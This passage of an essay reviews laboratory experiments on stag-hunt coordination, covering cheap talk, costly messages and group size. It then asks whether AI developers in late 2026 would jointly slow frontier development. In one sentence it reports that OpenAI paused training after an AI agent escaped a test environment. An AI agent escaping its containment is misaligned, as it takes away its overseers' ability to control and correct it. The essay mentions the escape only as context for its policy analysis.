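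It is less clear whether both players need to speak. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling suggest why two-way messages might work better. They consider a player who expects others to choose at random but to announce their choice honestly. If only this player speaks, they learn nothing about what the partner will do, so they announce and choose the risk-dominant action. If the partner speaks too, the player can respond to the partner's message. This would explain why two-way messages worked so much better for Cooper and colleagues. But Ellingsen and Östling also cite an experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005), with somewhat different payoffs, in which both players chose stag 52% of the time with one-way messages and 34% with two-way messages. When two people speak at the same time, their messages can conflict, and neither then knows which one to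 follow.

### Messages in larger groups

Blume and Ortmann let each member of a nine-person group announce an effort level before each of eight rounds. Everyone saw how many people had announced each level. In the minimum-effort game, a majority ended at effort 7 in six of the eight groups with announcements and in none of the four without. In the median game, a majority did so in seven of the eight groups with announcements and in two of the eight without.

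The messages made no clear difference to first choices in the minimum-effort game, where about 80% chose 7 with or without them. They helped later, perhaps because people who had just seen a low minimum could also see that most of the group still intended to choose 7.

Earnings show how much the messages helped better than whether a majority chose effort 7, since one low choice reduces everyone else's earnings. A player could earn $10.40 over the eight rounds if everyone always chose 7, and could guarantee $5.60 by always choosing 1. Groups without messages averaged about $4.40, so their members would have earned more on average by always choosing 1. With messages, the average rose to $7.60. One group earned the full $10.40, while another averaged $3.90, less than any group without messages. In the groups that failed, many people announced 7 and then chose a lower number.

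It probably matters that everyone could speak and see the messages. Ellingsen and Östling show in their model that if one person stays silent, the others cannot tell what the group's minimum will be, so the reason to trust the remaining messages no longer holds. They also quote a review by Camerer and Weber (2007), which concludes that large groups need messages from all players and public knowledge of those messages.

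### When sending a message is optional or costly

In *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016), 250 people played the 1,000/0/800 game for 40 rounds with randomly changing partners. Some could choose whether to send a free message, others could choose whether to pay to send one, and a comparison group could not send messages.

| Cost of a message | Sent a message proposing stag | Chose stag |
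|---|---|---|
| No messages available | – | 42% |
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

Even a cost of 10 points, 1% of the payoff from a shared stag, discouraged most people from sending messages, but they still chose stag nearly as often as when messages were free. Being able to send a message seems to have helped even when nobody sent one.

Blume and colleagues explain this by forward induction, which means inferring a player's intentions from the options that player passed up. Suppose both players expect to stay silent and choose hare, for 800 points each. If one of them unexpectedly pays 10 to propose stag, the partner can infer that the sender will choose stag, because paying and then choosing hare would leave only 790. The partner should then choose stag too, which makes the message worth sending and upsets the original expectation. The same reasoning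 does not upset an expectation of silence followed by stag, because that already pays 1,000 and no message can improve on it. Nor does it work with a message that costs 300, because even if both players then chose stag, the sender would keep only 700, less than hare pays without a message.

The rates at a cost of 300 support this explanation, because showing players the option to propose stag did not help when it was too expensive to use. The comparison group's average is a limited benchmark because it comes from only three sessions, two of which moved to hare and one to stag.

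Paying to take part can have a similar effect in groups. Devetag and Ortmann report that coordination failure disappeared when van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to play a median game and when Cachon and Camerer (1996) charged a fixed price. If a player has paid more than low effort can return, choosing low effort guarantees a loss, and the other players can work this out. But they have to know what that player paid. Charness notes that in Cachon and Camerer's experiment the median did not change when each player knew only about their own payment.

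Larger groups may not buy the communication they need. Blume and colleagues cite an experiment by Fehr (2011) in which two groups of three were about to merge and could vote for a costly messaging system. They rarely did, and the merged groups failed to coordinate. Kriss, Blume and Weber (2016) found similar behaviour with optional, costly messages in minimum-effort games. Pairs did well without paying to send messages, but people in larger groups seem to have underestimated how much they needed to communicate.

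## Can these experiments predict what AI developers will do?

The experiments suggest which conditions would make AI developers more likely to hold back together, but they don't show how likely developers are to do it. "Holding back" means delaying or limiting more capable systems until safety work catches up, and "racing" means building them as fast as possible. Holding back corresponds to playing stag only if a developer would rather hold back than race when it is sure its rivals will hold back. Researchers and developers disagree about whether this is true.

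### Which game are developers playing?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race in which the first team to finish wins. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, but taking care slows it down. The chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see a rival win. It also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, because a leader who sees a rival close behind can take little care without losing the lead. Stag-hunt experiments have little bearing on this model, since it has no second, better equilibrium that the teams could reach by trusting one another.

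Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give an account that can fit either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. They list five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate: it trusts the others to cooperate, gains more when everyone cooperates, loses less by cooperating alone, gains less by defecting alone, and suffers more when everyone defects. The first condition is a belief about the other companies, and the remaining four are changes to the payoffs R, S, T and P. In a stag hunt, each of these payoff changes enlarges the basin of stag.

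Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that governments pursuing superintelligence face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They think a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the technology and undermining democracy, so a government should prefer joint restraint.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes the other view in its headline. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that, the same month, employees of the leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. According to The Decoder, their statement said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. That complaint fits both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, because holding back alone is a bad outcome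 in each.

Whether a developer is playing a stag hunt depends largely on how dangerous it thinks its own system would be. If it thinks racing would probably cause a disaster that ruins it too, racing alone is worse for it than joint restraint. If it expects to manage the risk and win the market, racing alone may be better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and says that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Two developers with these different beliefs could be playing different games with the same technology. If even one of them prefers racing alone to joint restraint, a single encounter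 won't produce joint restraint, because that developer will race and its rival's best reply is to race too.

A developer may also think it would be safer than its rivals. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley gives the example of a company that puts the chance of a good outcome at about 80% if it builds the technology quickly itself and 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks worse than continuing, even to people who find a 20% risk alarming. This belief lowers the payoff of stopping alone, but it doesn't settle whether the company would race if all its rivals had stopped.

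### An invented example

The following payoffs are invented and measure nothing about real companies. They describe two developers that face a stag hunt.

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 6 |

Compared with racing, holding back gains 2 if the rival also holds back and loses 6 if the rival races. The basin of stag is therefore 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25, and a developer needs to be at least 75% confident that its rival will hold back to justify holding back itself. With four rivals who must all hold back, it needs to be about 93% confident in each, if their choices are independent.

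If a developer that held back alone got 4 instead of 0, the two-player threshold would fall to 50%, and the confidence needed in each of four rivals would fall to 84%. A developer would be in this position if customers, recruits or governments rewarded caution even when competitors raced. Amodei's "race to the top" is partly an attempt to bring this about. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that other companies become more interested in a responsible practice once candidates turn them down because of it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. If so, the strategy means that a developer loses less by holding back alone, but it also gives developers less reason to expect caution from one another.

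The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone gives a payoff of 12 instead of 8, because each developer then does better by racing whatever the other does. But developers release one generation of models after another, and a developer that races today may face a less cooperative rival next time. Suppose each developer chooses between racing in every generation and a conditional plan of holding back until the rival races, then racing in every later generation. If one developer always races and the other follows the conditional plan, the first gets 12 in the first generation and 6 in each later one, while the second gets 0 and then 6. The table shows the average payoff per generation, which depends on how likely another generation is.

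| Chance of another generation | Both conditional | Conditional against racer | Racer against conditional | Both always race | Basin of the conditional plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 6 | None |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 0.63 |

The choice between the two plans becomes a stag hunt once the chance of another generation exceeds one third. The conditional plan becomes risk dominant once that chance exceeds two thirds.

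In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) tested this kind of calculation against pooled data from experiments. When the conditional plan was not risk dominant, people cooperated little, even if cooperation was an equilibrium, and the size of the plan's basin made little difference. When the plan was risk dominant, cooperation increased with the size of the basin, though it did not always become the norm. The 16 stag hunts at Brown University produced a similar pattern.

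For AI, the weak point in this argument is its assumption that another generation will probably follow. If one generation could give its developer a permanent lead or cause a catastrophe, rivals might have no later round in which to respond. A developer that expects such a turning point soon has less reason to protect a cooperative relationship, so the more someone worries about a sudden jump in capability, the less repetition should reassure them.

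### How developers differ from laboratory players

A handful of companies build the most capable models, and each knows who the others are. Volunteers chose stag more often in small groups and with lasting partners, so these features favour holding back. Developers have fewer chances to learn than most volunteers had. Some experiments ran for 75 rounds, and a mistake in any one round lost volunteers very little money.

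Unequal positions probably make agreement harder. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked pairs of people to match each other's choice without talking. An obvious label helped them match when both would earn the same from it, but helped much less when one would earn slightly more. Those pairs failed to reach any equilibrium, rather than settling on the worse of two, but developers would face a similar difficulty in choosing among possible limits. A limit just above the leader's current model would restrict the leader first, while a freeze would preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower pace while his company was winning the race.

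Developers also disagree about the payoffs, and the effect of uncertainty seems to depend on what people are unsure of. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels gave some groups exact information about a shared payoff and others slightly inaccurate private estimates. Behaviour differed only a little. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012) found a much larger effect in a game where groups could prevent a catastrophe by contributing enough. Groups usually prevented it when they knew how much was enough, even if they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed. If the threshold is known, each contribution is worthwhile as long as the others do their part, as in a stag hunt. Uncertainty about the threshold tempts people to give a little less, as in a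 prisoner's dilemma. This may be the most relevant experiment for AI, because nobody knows at what level of capability developers would lose control of AI.

In most stag-hunt experiments, volunteers learned after each round what their partner or group had done, but AI developers often can't see what their rivals are doing. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that companies train frontier models in data centres with little outside visibility, unlike nuclear plants, which inspectors can physically examine. In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) found that cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell as the signals about past play became less accurate. People can partly adapt to such noise. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) randomly changed some of the players' choices, and many players overlooked a single apparent defection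 or returned to cooperating afterwards. But the noise in these experiments was random, whereas a company can decide what to reveal, so the experiments may understate the problem.

Greater openness can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. The evaluation organisation METR had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. Armstrong and colleagues' model is a further reason for developers to be careful about what they share. Evidence that a rival is keeping its promise should help cooperation, but evidence that the rival is only weeks behind could make the leader hurry.

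### Do organisations behave like students?

Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010), in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, ran several coordination games like the stag hunt with 1,101 participants, some deciding alone and others in teams of three. The teams reached better outcomes much more often. This is encouraging for AI developers if they face a stag hunt, since companies, like these teams, make large decisions through discussion.

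In a prisoner's dilemma, teams can cooperate less than individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut and colleagues, 2003) reviewed many experiments and found that groups generally compete more than individuals when each side can gain at the other's expense. Repetition may reverse this. *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games* (Kagel and McGee, 2016) found that two-person teams cooperated less than individuals at first but soon cooperated more. Whether cooperation is more likely when organisations decide, rather than individuals, therefore depends on which game they are playing.

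There is less evidence on professionals. In *Are Experienced Managers Experts at Overcoming Coordination Failure?* (2006), David Cooper put experienced managers and undergraduates in charge of simulated firms whose workers were stuck at low effort in a minimum-effort game. The managers got their firms out of low effort faster than the undergraduates did. In *Laboratory Experiments: Professionals versus Students* (2015), Fréchette reviewed 13 comparisons of the two groups across different kinds of games and found that most would have led to similar conclusions with either group. In these experiments, no participant answered to investors or risked a company or a catastrophe.

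Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The early experiments that made failure look common used large groups or steep penalties for cooperating alone, and usually prevented people from talking. Real organisations can often avoid these conditions. The argument is reasonable for colleagues in a firm, who can see one another's work and share an employer. It is weaker for AI developers, who can talk freely but may be unable to check what the others do, and who could lose a lot by cooperating alone. The survey also draws mainly on laboratory evidence, so its claim about behaviour outside the laboratory is an extrapolation.

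### What developers said and did in late 2026

Cheap talk, an action that gives something up, and a verifiable commitment carry different weight in the experiments. A developer makes a verifiable commitment when it states what it will do and lets others check that it does so.

Anthropic gave up time against its competitors when it delayed training its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. He called this delay very substantial, given that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees moved from work on advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment.

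It is harder to judge how big a sacrifice the measures are. Lifland's group modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors apparently did not see the measures as a serious sacrifice, although a share price can rise for other reasons.

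In Blume and colleagues' stag hunt, a partner could infer from a paid message that the sender would choose stag. Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence of its intentions, because better security would also help a company that plans to race in January by making its next model harder to steal. Another LessWrong commenter asked whether the delay was a real pause or part of a normal training cycle, which outsiders could not determine without access to the company's plans and computing records. Even if the delay was as costly as Amodei suggests, it shows only what Anthropic did for six weeks, and the experiments cannot be used to predict whether it would keep holding back if its rivals did not follow.

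OpenAI's proposal of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, was a message in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that leaving the first limit unspecified matters a great deal, since people in their experiments cooperated much better when they knew exactly what they had to do.

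OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", but the pause followed an AI agent's escape from a test environment. A company that would normally race might also pause after such an incident, so the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back as part of an agreement.

In an earlier version of OpenAI's idea, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's record. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) by publishing Anthropic's own record and offering to work on shared measures. The offer was a message, while releasing the data was an action that required a small sacrifice, because developers rarely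 share such figures. The release also gave both sides something to compare.

The reply also shows why agreeing in principle may not be enough. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss doesn't measure. A company could then stay within the agreed limit and keep racing. In the laboratory, everyone agrees on what choosing stag means, so cheap-talk experiments cannot show whether promises would work while developers still disagree about what counts as holding back.

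The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, is a set of public promises, some of which outsiders could check. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose known risks and build mechanisms for shutting down their models. It also asks them to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". But it sets no shared limit on capability, so a company could keep every promise in it and still race. The closest thing to a verifiable commitment is Anthropic's separate decision to admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access. They could check whether the company kept a promise to hold back, if it made one.

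Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Call. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. In Ellingsen and Östling's model of group messages, one silent player is enough to undermine the rest. How far that applies here depends on whether a single developer racing would defeat the Call's purpose. If it would, the missing signatures matter more than the existing ones. If restraint by most of the leading companies would still make everyone much safer, a partial agreement could be worth keeping. Others could also join the declaration, which is open to new endorsements according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).
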